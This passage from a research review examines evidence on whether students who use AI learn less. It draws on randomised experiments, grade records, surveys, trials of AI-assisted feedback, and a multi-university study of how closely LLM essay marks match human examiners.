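This result can't be applied directly to university essays. GPT-4o marked the letters on how well they followed the five principles that the AI tool had been built to apply. Its marks agreed fairly well with those of two human raters, but the advantage looked small to ordinary readers. In the experiment with 2,238 people, letters by those who had practised with AI won 54% of the hypothetical interviews, compared with 50% for those who had practised alone. Participants used the tool only once, for about four minutes, and someone tidying up a cover letter doesn't have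 to find an argument or change their mind about it.

### Fractions and puzzles

Results from other kinds of task are less favourable to AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems with GPT-5 available, then removed the AI without warning. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

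In the better controlled of two fraction experiments, with 585 people in the final analysis, those who had been given AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone throughout. In the earlier experiment, the AI group also skipped more of the final problems, 20% against 11%. That gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers excluded people who did badly during practice, and AI could hide a weak participant's mistakes. When they fixed this, the difference in skipping was too small to rule out chance.

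Results here also varied with what people asked the AI for. In the AI group, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as those without AI. All these groups had done similarly well on a first test, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were worse at fractions, although they could still have been less motivated.

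Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern among Turkish secondary school pupils practising mathematics. The Transmitter's *Many students want to learn to use artificial intelligence responsibly* reports that pupils who practised with unrestricted ChatGPT later did 17% worse without it than pupils who had never had it. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of solutions. They scored 127% higher during practice than pupils without AI, but about the same as them on the later unaided test.

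Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the cost of asking AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when the cost was low, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Predictions based on their scores with AI also overestimated what they could do alone. A lecturer who judges a student's ability by essays written with AI could make the same error.

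### Why the results differ

The main experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Study | Design | Task | Delay before test | Result with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates, time capped | Study a topic and write an essay | None; one week | 7.2 points higher; 3.9 points higher |
| Barcaui | 120 undergraduates, time not capped | Prepare a talk | 45 days | 11 points lower |
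| Kosmyna and colleagues | 54 adults, three groups | Write short essays | None | Worse at quoting own essay |
| Cairo University | Nearly 100 undergraduates | Write three graded essays | Not reported | More risk-taking in a game |
| Lira and colleagues | 2,238 adults in one of three experiments | Rewrite a cover letter | None; one day | 0.38 SD better; 0.41 SD better |
| Liu and colleagues | 585 adults in one of three experiments | Solve fraction problems | None | 6 points lower |

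(SD = standard deviations.)

Study time is probably the main reason the Middlebury and Brazilian results point in opposite directions. AI can change both how much students learn per hour and how many hours they study. Contractor and Reyes held study time almost constant and found that AI added about a quarter to what students learned in the session. Barcaui let study time vary, and the ChatGPT group studied for 45% less time.

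If learning were proportional to study time, a student who learned a quarter more per hour but worked 45% fewer hours would learn about 30% less overall (1.25 × 0.55 ≈ 0.69). This rough illustration probably overstates the loss, since the last hour of study tends to teach less than the first, but it shows that both results could be correct. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary school students by Strömberg and colleagues, which found that the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as much time on homework as other students got equally good exam results.

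People also used AI differently in the two studies. At Middlebury, only 9% of AI users purely delegated, while 61% of those with AI in the fractions experiment mainly asked for answers. Incentives may explain some of this. The Middlebury students knew a test would follow the essay, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a $100 prize draw. The people solving fractions were paid the same however many they got right, and didn't know that the AI would be taken away. This fits the earlier picture-copying experiments on cognitive offloading, in which people who knew about a memory test could largely make up for relying on an aid. A student who expects a supervised exam may therefore use the same chatbot differently from one who only has to hand in an essay.

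The tests measure different things. ChatGPT's explanation of carbon capture helps with factual questions about carbon capture. A well-written cover letter shows nearly everything the letter-writing test measured. The answer to a fraction problem doesn't show how to reach it, so people who copy it miss the method they need later. An essay is in between, because a reader can see its structure and evidence but not the claims the writer tried and gave up.

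People who have used AI don't usually do worse when researchers later test them without it. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments, in subjects from mathematics to medicine, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. However, many experiments in this field use tutoring systems with built-in restrictions, and students may not choose such a system when an ordinary chatbot will write the essay for them.

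No experiment here had students write with AI for a term and then argue about an unfamiliar subject without it. The closest is the second Middlebury essay, on a topic the students had already studied. It suggests they knew more about carbon capture and could use that knowledge, but they might not have argued any better about something new.

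## Do grades and surveys show a loss of skill?

The best non-experimental evidence of lost skill comes from a mathematics platform, where college students now spend less time on problems AI can solve and do worse on them when supervised. Course grades show little sign of a loss, but they are a poor measure of what students can do alone. Surveys mainly measure how students believe AI has affected them.

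### Grades in take-home and exam courses

If AI helps students learn, they should do better in both essays and supervised exams, so grades should rise by similar amounts in all courses. If AI does the work for them, it can raise their marks on essays but not on supervised exams, so grades should rise more in courses that rely on take-home work.

Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan tested this in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, using records from a public university in the US Midwest. The records cover 138,386 students in 72,730 course offerings between autumn 2016 and autumn 2025.

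The researchers used a language model to estimate, from course syllabi, how much of each final grade came from unsupervised work that students could do with AI, such as essays, homework and open-book exams. Closed-book exams, presentations and live demonstrations didn't count. The model's estimates differed from human labels by about 6 percentage points on average. The researchers used each course's 2019 figure throughout, so a later switch to exams didn't change a course's place in the comparison. The main analysis covered 1,391 courses with about 123,000 students.

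They then compared how grades changed after ChatGPT's release in courses with more take-home work and in courses with less. This difference-in-differences design accounts for grade inflation that affects all courses and for grades already being higher in take-home courses.

Choosing the "before" period is difficult because the pandemic came just before ChatGPT. Teaching moved online, and most courses temporarily relied on take-home work. From 2020 to 2022, grades in fully take-home courses fell by about 0.06 points relative to fully supervised ones, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and a B is worth 3.

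If the pandemic's effects had disappeared by 2023, the right baseline is 2016 to 2019, and the estimated effect of AI is a rise of 0.010 points in take-home course grades, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the effects fully persisted, the right baseline is 2020 to 2022. Grades in take-home courses were relatively low in those years, so the estimated rise is larger, at 0.071 points, and unlikely to be due to chance. The true effect is probably between these two estimates.

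Even the larger estimate is small. The study rules out a rise in grades of more than 0.11 points, just over a third of the gap between a B− and a B. That is the limit for a course with only take-home work compared with a course with none, so the effect on a typical course would be about half as big. Failure rates didn't clearly change, and neither strong nor weak students clearly gained.

Two other studies found signs that students are using AI to do their work. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) analysed 319 courses at a Texas university and found that the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in the courses most exposed to AI. The rise was about 16 points larger in courses where homework counted for more of the grade, and close to zero in the other courses. If students had been learning more, grades should have risen in both kinds of course.

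The 13 points are the difference between a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks and one with none. Such tasks made up 24% of the average course, which implies a rise of about 3 points.

*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) found that grades at an Israeli university rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses where students could use AI. The rise was less certain in some of the stricter comparisons.

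The results of the three studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues put them on a common scale and found that most of the differences could be due to chance. Together, the studies make a small AI-related rise in take-home grades fairly likely.

### Why stable grades don't prove stable learning

A final grade can stay the same while a student learns less. Suppose AI adds six marks to a student's essays, but the student practises less and loses six marks in the exam. If essays and exams count equally, the final grade doesn't change.

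Lecturers can also hide a change by marking more strictly or adjusting grades to fit the usual distribution. They don't seem to have abandoned take-home work, though. In the Michigan study, it still made up 50% to 63% of the typical student's grade after ChatGPT's release.

The comparison could also miss a decline in learning caused by AI if it happened in every course, because grades might fall equally in both kinds. Courses with a lot of take-home work already averaged 3.62 out of 4 before the pandemic, so their grades had limited room to rise.

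The researchers checked whether grades still separate students who arrived with different test scores. Before the pandemic, students who scored 100 points higher on the SAT, a US admissions test, earned grades 0.21 points higher on average in the same course. That link has weakened overall, but not detectably more in take-home courses than in others. This is some reassurance that AI hasn't erased the differences between students. It doesn't show how much they learned, because they could all have learned less and kept the same ranking.

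Hausman and colleagues tried to measure lost skill more directly by looking at second-year grades among students who had been able to use AI in their first-year courses. In second-year courses that relied on work AI couldn't do, these students scored about 0.5 points out of 100 lower than expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their slides, the researchers conclude that AI undermines basic skills, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

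Comparing homework scores with exam scores can reveal a problem that doesn't show in a final grade. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) reports that homework scores predicted midterm exam scores moderately well in business calculus (a correlation of about 0.50) but poorly in a more advanced calculus course (0.19 to 0.29). AI use is a plausible reason for the weaker correlation, although homework and exams can also test different things.

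Even a large gap between scores on two exams can be hard to interpret. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) examines a welfare economics course whose enrolment rose to 86, from the usual 30 or so, after the professor announced a take-home midterm. Many students gave the same convoluted proof that ChatGPT produced, and the professor later voided the midterm. Because 27 students dropped the course or skipped the final exam, the class averages for the two exams come from different groups of students.

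### Less time, less knowledge

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues found clearer signs of harm on ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. They analysed 3.2 million learning records from 2015 to 2025 for students from fifth grade to college.

The study compares word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems are much harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students had simply become faster at mathematics, they should have sped up on both.

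Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. Older students probably have easier access to AI and work with less supervision.

To see whether this affected learning, the researchers used a placement test that decides which mathematics course a new college student can take. Students sat it either with or without supervision. The table shows how results on word problems changed relative to graph problems over the same number of quarters:

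| Test conditions | Time spent answering | Odds of a correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | No detectable change | 25% lower |
| Unsupervised | 11.6% less | 85% higher |

Odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If students used to get 60% of the supervised questions right, a 25% fall in the odds would bring them down to about 53%.

Students seemed to know more when they could use AI during the test and less when they couldn't. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use readily explains the whole pattern.

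The evidence on study time is stronger than the evidence on lost knowledge. The supervised result rests on 6,698 answers, and the fall in the odds could plausibly be from 2% to 44%. These answers date back only to mid-2020, so all those from before ChatGPT were given during the pandemic. If disrupted schooling had weakened students' reading, they might have done worse on supervised word problems, while AI still raised scores on unsupervised ones. But weaker reading wouldn't explain why students also spent less time studying these problems.

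The researchers never observed anyone using AI, and the study-time data came from a different group of students than the placement test results. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

The ALEKS results and the Michigan grades may differ mainly because they measure different things. ALEKS tests particular mathematical skills and separates supervised from unsupervised answers. A course grade combines many kinds of work, and the lecturer can adjust it. The unsupervised gains and supervised losses on ALEKS could largely cancel out in a course that counted both.

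The tasks also differ. As with the fraction problems described earlier, students can copy the answer to a word problem without learning the method, while an essay leaves them more to decide. The ALEKS result therefore makes a loss of essay-writing skill more plausible but doesn't measure it.

### What students say about their own reliance

Surveys cover more kinds of AI use than the platform data, but they depend on students' own judgements. Manikonda, Si and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning*, surveyed 118 students in 12 AI-related courses at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the United States. The reliance scale described earlier measures what students hand over to AI. This survey also measures "early reliance", which means turning to AI before thinking on their own, searching or asking the instructor.

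Students who relied more on AI early on reported both more academic benefits, such as better grades, and more harm. Using AI to organise ideas, check work or solve problems was associated with a more positive experience overall and had no clear link to reported harm.

The survey also measured "evaluation literacy", based on how confident students were in judging AI's output and how important they thought it was to check it. It didn't test how well they could evaluate an AI answer. The link between early reliance on AI and reported harm was strongest among students with high evaluation literacy and absent among those well below average, though one might expect evaluation literacy to protect students. Perhaps students who care about checking are quicker to notice harm, or they worry more about it.

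Students who thought their instructor discouraged AI reported a less positive experience than those whose instructor allowed it with limits. Course policy had no clear link to reported harm. The harm score combined damage to critical thinking with stress and the worry that classmates were gaining an unfair advantage, so a student could have a high score without having lost any skill.

Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, analysed answers from 313 university students in China. About 75% said their growing skill with AI had improved their assignment grades, and 61% said the same of their exam grades. The lower figure for exams is what one would expect if some of the benefit disappears when students can't use AI, but Fan and Liu didn't check the students' actual grades.

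The researchers also interviewed 18 students. Some thought through a problem before asking AI, while others relied on it more under deadline pressure. One described skipping steps, "so there is less of my own logical thinking". Fan and Liu say the interviews don't demonstrate cognitive decline.

### Which way does the link run?

As with the Hong Kong questionnaire on disengagement, the direction of cause is unclear. Heavy AI use could weaken critical thinking, or students who are weak at critical thinking could rely more on AI. Something else, such as a lack of interest or a demanding job, may also lead students both to use AI and to practise less.

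The same problem affects studies that use real exam results. *Argus* (2026) scored programming homework for signs of AI use. Students with the lowest AI-use scores averaged 73.6% in their exams, compared with 68.7% for the next-lowest group. AI use may have left the second group less prepared, or they may have used AI because they were already struggling.

By measuring students' ability before they start using AI, researchers could compare students who began at the same level. Differences in motivation could still distort the comparison, a problem that the randomised experiments avoid.

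Another weakness of reports of decline is that they rely on students' memories of how they used to think. Students may blame AI when their courses have become harder, or judge themselves more harshly because they have learned to recognise a weak argument. They may also miss a real decline if AI keeps their work looking good. In the Middlebury experiment, students without AI access greatly overestimated how much AI would have improved their test scores.

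Some students also hide their AI use. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it. If heavy users often describe themselves as light users, a survey may misstate the link between AI use and skill even if it measures skill accurately.

To measure a decline in skill, researchers would have to give students comparable tests without AI at two points in time. Neither Manikonda and colleagues nor Fan and Liu did this, so their surveys can show that some students feel less capable, but not that their skills have declined.

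## Do students learn from AI feedback or come to depend on it?

AI feedback can improve the draft it comments on, but there is little evidence that it makes students better at working without it. In an experiment with 1,625 students, those who lost their AI prompts after four weeks did worse work than those who kept them. In another experiment, AI-assisted comments led to better essays but not to better scores on a quiz soon afterwards. The case for AI feedback is stronger where students would otherwise get few or no comments.

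### Fixing a text or learning a principle

Psychologists use the term "transfer" for learning that carries over from one task to another. A comment can fix an essay without producing any.

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, give the example of a student in an introductory economics course who confused "demand" with "quantity demanded" when writing about a tax on water. To economists, "demand" means how much people would buy at each possible price. A tax raises the price, so people buy less and the quantity demanded falls, but demand stays the same.

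One teaching assistant gave the correction, which a student could copy into the essay and still repeat the mistake a month later when writing about a petrol tax. Another assistant, working from an AI suggestion, asked the student to explain the difference between the two terms and recommended drawing a graph. This comment is more likely to teach the principle, although a student could still pass the question to a chatbot.

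A better revision shows only that the student acted on the AI's comment. As with AI-written essays, the test of learning is later work the student does without help.

### When the prompts stopped

Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of AI assistance on student agency*, looked at such later work by students doing peer review in 10 courses. For the first four weeks, software checked the students' reviews and prompted them to improve any that were too general or lacked detail.

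The software used older techniques, not a chatbot. These included rules for detecting whether a review contained a suggestion, measures of how similar texts are in meaning, and comparisons with the same student's earlier reviews.

For the next four weeks, the researchers split the students into four groups:

| Help in the second four weeks | Result |
| --- | --- |
| AI prompts, as before | Best reviews, equalled only by the group with both kinds of help |
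| No help | Worse reviews than with prompts |
| A checklist for monitoring their own work | Partly made up for the loss of the prompts |
| AI prompts and a checklist | No better than prompts alone |

Darvishi and colleagues conclude that students tended to rely on the prompts rather than learn from them. A teaching adviser recommends the study in the University of Virginia's *Impact of AI Assistance on Student Agency*. The adviser thinks this reliance probably won't occur every time a course uses AI, but wants staff to design assignments with the risk in mind.

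Another possible explanation for the drop in quality is that some students had learned what a good review looks like but stopped making the effort when a poor one no longer triggered a prompt. The partial success of the checklists fits this explanation, because a checklist reminds students what to do, as a prompt does, but doesn't tell them where they have gone wrong.

The experiment also can't show that the prompts made anyone worse at reviewing. Unlike the fraction experiments described earlier, it had no group that practised without help, because all the students had prompts for the first four weeks.

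Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) add in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* that the study inferred students' agency, meaning their control over their own learning, from the quality of their reviews rather than measuring it. PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it* also cautions that reviewing learning resources may not be typical of other kinds of study.

### Better essays, same quiz scores

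Lu and colleagues tested AI-assisted comments on essays in a 2025 trial with 354 economics students at the University of Michigan. The students wrote one essay about a policy, such as a minimum price for almond milk, and another proposing a solution to a market failure they had found in a news article. For each essay, they submitted a draft, received comments from a teaching assistant and revised it.

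The AI tool, FeedbackWriter, used GPT-4o to work through the marking criteria one at a time. It picked out the relevant sentences, judged whether they met the criterion and suggested a comment. If the essay didn't meet the criterion, the comment was meant to hint at the problem without giving away the answer. The assistants could use, edit or ignore each suggestion, and students saw only those an assistant chose to include.

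The researchers randomly chose which of the 11 assistants had the tool for the first essay and swapped the groups for the second. Assistants without the tool had the same criteria and a collection of comments from earlier semesters.

Students improved their essays whether or not the assistants who commented on them had AI suggestions. The average score rose from 47% to 69% with the suggestions and from 50% to 67% without them. After adjusting for other differences, Lu and colleagues estimate that the suggestions added 5 percentage points (0.50 standard deviations), or roughly two more criteria met.

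Part of the reason may be that students got more feedback. Assistants wrote an average of 286 words per essay with the tool and 157 without it, in about the same time. An automated analysis also found that 93% of the criticisms and suggestions written with the tool supported independent learning, compared with 82% of those written without it.

The scores may exaggerate how much the essays benefited, because GPT-4o assigned them using the same procedure that produced the suggestions. If it wrongly marked a point as missing, an assistant might have suggested adding what GPT-4o would check for next time. A human expert checked 60 essays and agreed with 85% of GPT-4o's judgements, so the scores largely reflect what was in the essays.

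The day after the revised essay was due, students could take a quiz on the same economic ideas for extra credit. Those who had received AI-assisted comments did no better on it than those who had not. Their raw average was slightly higher, at 59% against 56%, but more of the results in the group without AI came from the second of two quizzes, on which scores were about 35 points lower. That imbalance alone would produce a gap of about 3 points. After adjusting for it and other differences, Lu and colleagues found that the AI group scored less than one point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

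The study's analysis compares students whose revised essays were equally good, which could hide anything they learned by revising more thoroughly. However, the study's estimates suggest that this hidden benefit would be only about half a point.

Lu and colleagues think one revision may give students too little practice. For example, an essay usually offers only one chance to propose a policy for a market failure. This is plausible, but it applies equally to comments written without AI. Every student in the trial received comments of some kind, so the trial can't show how much students learned from either kind.

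### Comments that students like and comments that help

At Michigan, a person decided which AI comments students saw. *Teacher, peer, or AI?*, by Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues, compared feedback from AI alone with feedback from teachers and other students. The 90 participants were taking a bachelor's course in education at the University of Zurich. For an assessed text about a fictitious school, they identified where it could improve, proposed strategies and discussed the limits of those strategies.

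The researchers randomly assigned each student to receive comments from a teacher, another student or a customised version of GPT-4 that had the course slides and readings. Students weren't told which source their comments came from. All the comments followed the same criteria and template, and arrived a week after the student submitted the text. People can learn from giving feedback, so every student first reviewed a classmate's work to avoid giving the group with comments from other students an extra advantage.

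Students rated the teachers' comments the least fair, at 6.7 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for other students' comments and 8.5 for the AI's. They also found the teachers' comments harder to accept than other students', and were less willing to revise in response.

The teachers' comments improved students' arguments more than the AI's did. After revision, students with teacher comments averaged 3.04 out of 4 for argument, compared with 2.59 for those with AI comments, a large difference (0.82 standard deviations). They also did better on formal quality, which includes referencing and typing errors, averaging 4.64 out of 6 compared with 4.17 for students with AI comments. Comments from other students were as useful as teachers' for formal quality. Teacher, AI and student comments had similar effects on content.

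These scores are adjusted for first-draft quality, which averaged 2.56 for argument and 4.16 for formal quality. Students who received AI comments therefore made almost no progress on either.

Weidlich and colleagues suggest that AI comments may have seemed fairer because they were more supportive, perhaps to the point of flattery. If so, the comments may have been easy to accept because they required less of students. But students don't always prefer AI comments when they can't tell the source. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which students rejected more than 40% of AI comments on their academic writing but less than 20% of instructors' comments.

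Students who valued feedback more at the start of the course improved their arguments the most after teacher comments. Students with the least positive attitudes toward feedback gained no clear advantage from having a teacher.

Each group had only about 30 students, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Newer models may also give better comments than GPT-4 did. The researchers looked only at revisions of the same text, so they can't say whether students learned anything from the teachers' comments that they could use in their next essay.

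The Zurich and Michigan results are compatible. The Michigan criteria mostly covered whether an essay made a particular economic point, such as that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax. AI is probably better at checking for points like this than at identifying why an argument doesn't work. The Michigan assistants could also add their own comments and leave out poor suggestions.

### Help that students ask for

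What students learn from AI feedback may also depend on who decides when they get it. Dai and colleagues at Tsinghua University studied this in two five-week experiments with physics students at a Chinese secondary school. Physics problems are very different from university essays, but the experiments measured the effect on exam results rather than on corrected work.

The final analysis of the first experiment included 121 students. Teachers required students to report the homework problems they got wrong. One group received the same problems again two and seven days later, along with AI-written hints and the workbook's solutions. Their instructions were to try each problem alone, then use the hint, and look at the solution only if they were still stuck. A second group received the problems and solutions without hints, and a third received nothing extra.

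In the second experiment, with 266 students, the system gave help only when students asked for it. One group could choose a hint, an explanation of a concept or more practice problems. Another could report a difficulty, but the system chose what help to give. A third group had no access to the system.

The table shows how much better or worse each group did in the exam than students without the extra help, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

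| Earlier exam results | Required: AI hints and solutions | Required: solutions only | On request: student chose help | On request: system chose help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest third | +0.67* | +0.74 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Middle third | +0.10 | −0.54* | −0.03 | +0.11 |
| Top third | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.38* | +0.31 |

The weakest students gained when they had to use the system, and the strongest gained when they could choose their own help. A plausible reason is that students have to know what they don't understand before they can ask about it.

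However, the weakest students did about as well with only the workbook's solutions, so their gain may have come from trying the problems again rather than from the AI.

The results for individual groups are also fragile. The lowest third in the first experiment had just 39 students, spread over three conditions. If none of the help had any effect, 12 comparisons like these would produce at least one statistically significant result nearly half the time. None of the four kinds of help had a clear effect on students as a whole. In the second experiment, fewer than half of the students offered help used it.

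Dai and colleagues also used questionnaires to measure autonomy, which includes habits such as setting goals and monitoring progress. Among the weakest students, those who could choose their own help reported less autonomy afterwards than those without help, by 0.38 standard deviations. This supports the worry about dependence, but AI may not be the main cause. In the first experiment, the strongest students reported less control over their own learning with AI hints (0.48 standard deviations lower) and with workbook solutions alone (0.97 lower). Having someone else decide what to practise may have been enough to cause this effect.

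*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the study's researchers, describes a more direct comparison. All learners received tips from an AI tutor at key moments, but some could also ask for help whenever they wanted. The researchers found that this extra access can reduce practice and long-term skill, even when learners know it harms their learning.

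The strongest physics students seem to be an exception, but they had to submit their requests on paper and wait until the next day for a reply. That gave them time to keep working on the problem, whereas a chatbot answers within seconds.

### When the alternative is no feedback

An attentive teacher may be the wrong standard for judging AI feedback, since many students get few written comments from anyone. The Zurich teachers had about 30 minutes for each text, which a lecturer with several hundred students can't match. Weidlich and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and colleagues in which AI comments improved students' revisions and motivation compared with no comments.

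Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, tested whether AI drafts would lead teaching assistants to comment more often on students' work. The Princeton researchers ran a semester-long trial in an advanced machine-learning course with 11 assistants and 88 students. Assistants had to mark every homework answer, but comments were optional and had been rare in earlier years. For a random half of the answers, assistants saw a short comment drafted by OpenAI's o4-mini after marking, which they could send, edit or ignore.

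Assistants commented on 32.5% of answers when they saw an AI draft and 21.7% when they didn't. Most answers were correct and needed little comment. When answers had mistakes, assistants commented on 83.7% of them with a draft and 64.9% without one.

The extra comments don't seem to have lowered the quality of the feedback. Three course experts compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which involved AI. They preferred the comment from the AI condition in 62% of pairs and the other in 4%, and had no preference in the rest. Most preferences were mild, and the experts usually preferred a comment because it was more specific. Students rated comments from the two conditions equally useful.

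The drafts also helped assistants find mistakes they had missed. After reading the draft, they said they would have given a lower mark in 3.9% of cases.

But the assistants spent about 11 seconds longer on each answer when they had an AI draft, partly because they wrote more comments and partly because they had to check and edit the draft. The share of answers that received a comment also fell over the semester, from 50% on the first assignment to 21% on the last with drafts, and from 40% to 8% without them. One assistant described ignoring the drafts towards the end of the semester just to get the marking done.

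Because the comparison was with no draft, a simple reminder or a standard template might have produced some of the same increase. The trial also didn't measure learning. A student who finds out why an answer is wrong probably has a better chance of getting the next one right, but the Michigan quiz results are a reason not to assume this.

In interviews, students said they couldn't tell which comments AI had helped to write, but they wanted a person to stay involved. In both the Princeton and Michigan trials, a human assistant decided which feedback to send. A student who pastes a draft into a chatbot has to judge the comments alone, which may be hard for students who can't yet see the flaws in their own arguments.

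## How closely do AI marks match those of human examiners?

AI marks match human marks on university essays only moderately well. In a Cambridge-led study of psychology essays, three leading models combined put between 35% and 63% of essays in the same degree class as the examiner, depending on the university. They overmarked the weakest essays and undermarked the strongest, and style affected their marks more than it affected examiners' marks. Studies of other kinds of exam have found closer agreement. Human examiners also often disagree with each other.

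### How a model produces a mark

A lecturer gets a mark from an LLM by sending it the essay with written instructions. The instructions usually include the marking scale and a request to act as an examiner. They may also include the rubric, some sample marks or the share of essays that normally get each grade. The model then generates a mark the same way it generates any other text.

British universities generally mark out of 100 and group the marks into classes. A First is 70 or above, an upper second (2:1) is 60 to 69, a lower second (2:2) is 50 to 59, a Third is 40 to 49, and anything lower is a fail.

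### Three measures of agreement

Suppose an examiner and an AI system mark the same four essays:

| Essay | Examiner | AI | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 45 (Third) | 55 (2:2) | +10 |
| B | 55 (2:2) | 55 (2:2) | 0 |
| C | 65 (2:1) | 65 (2:1) | 0 |
| D | 75 (First) | 65 (2:1) | −10 |

Band agreement is the share of essays that the AI and the human examiner put in the same class, here two out of four, or 50%. It's easy to understand but crude, since it counts marks of 69 and 70 as a disagreement and marks of 60 and 69 as a match.

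The mean difference here is zero if the plus and minus signs are kept, which makes the AI seem neither generous nor harsh. Ignoring the signs shows that the AI is wrong by an average of 5 marks.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the disagreements with those expected by chance. It squares each gap between marks, so a gap of two classes counts four times as much as a gap of one. In the example, the squared gaps average 0.5. Shuffling the AI's marks randomly among the essays would raise that average to 1.5. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 0.67.

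*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was the most common measure of agreement in the studies it reviewed. Identical marks give a QWK of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. On a widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

### Psychology essays at three universities

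The OpRaise group published its first results in May 2026. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) followed in October with the full analysis, including details of the methods and errors. For the study, 125 students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities volunteered 761 psychology essays and other long assignments that examiners had already marked for the students' degrees.

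The researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark every essay, without showing them any sample essays. They first tried 27 versions of the instruction on 153 of the essays. The versions differed in how much of the rubric they included, whether they described the usual spread of marks, and whether the model had to give a mark directly, consider each criterion first or choose a class first. They then had each model mark the other 608 essays using the version of the instruction that had made it most accurate.

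The table shows results for the three models combined, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The last column is a comparison based on the study's figures for how many essays the examiners gave a 2:1.

| University | Same class as examiner | Average gap in marks | QWK | Same class if every essay got a 2:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 53% |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | About 50% |
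| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.34 | 36% |

On band agreement alone, the models did little better at Nottingham than a program that gave every essay a 2:1, and no better at Manchester. QWK is a fairer measure, because such a program would score zero. By that measure, the models had some ability to tell better essays from worse ones.

More detailed instructions didn't reliably help. The full rubric didn't make any model more accurate, and it made Gemini's marks worse by an average of 1.3 points. Telling the models how many essays usually get each class made Claude and Gemini about half a mark more accurate but didn't help GPT. The best instruction differed between models, and there was no sign that the best one at one university would also be best at another.

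It isn't clear why the AI did so much worse at Manchester. The researchers initially suspected the spread of grades, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. In the later analysis, the mix of grades explained only 12% of the difference in average error between Manchester and Cambridge. Even for essays that examiners marked in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester and 2.4 at Cambridge. The Cambridge essays were exam answers, while Manchester's were coursework that included research reports, case studies and reflective writing. The assignments, the students' writing and the consistency of the human marks could all have contributed. A university therefore can't assume that a system tested elsewhere will work as well on its own essays.

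### Marks pulled towards the middle

All three models gave too many middling marks. On average, they overmarked essays below 50 by 11.6 marks and undermarked Firsts by 11.9. They were most accurate for essays in the low 60s.

If examiners marked two essays 75 and 50, the study's average trend implies AI marks of roughly 64 and 57, which reduces the gap from 25 marks to about 7. The first essay would drop from a clear First to a 2:1. The second would stay in the same class but move from just above a Third to close to a 2:1. A failing essay marked 38 would need only two more marks to pass.

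This fault is hard to correct. Warning the models that AI markers tend to avoid extreme marks didn't make any of them more accurate. The researchers also tried stretching the AI marks to match the spread of human marks. This raised QWK but increased the average error, because it also magnified the models' mistakes on individual essays. Adding a fixed number of marks worked better for Claude, which marked too low overall, but the same addition can't correct the marks of both weak and strong essays.

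Asking a second model to check the first wouldn't solve the problem either. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of essays, whereas Corsi and colleagues would expect 19% if the models' errors were unrelated. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester, where they agreed least with the examiners. They also gave nearly the same marks when they marked an essay again, so consistent AI marks are not necessarily accurate.

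### Credit for style

The models' second main fault was responding too much to the surface of the writing. OpRaise found that the models gave higher marks to longer essays and to essays with more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences and more linking words.

In the full analysis, human marks also rose with length and richness of vocabulary. Sentence complexity was weakly linked to AI marks but not to human marks. The language measures and the university together explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks, but only 11% in human marks.

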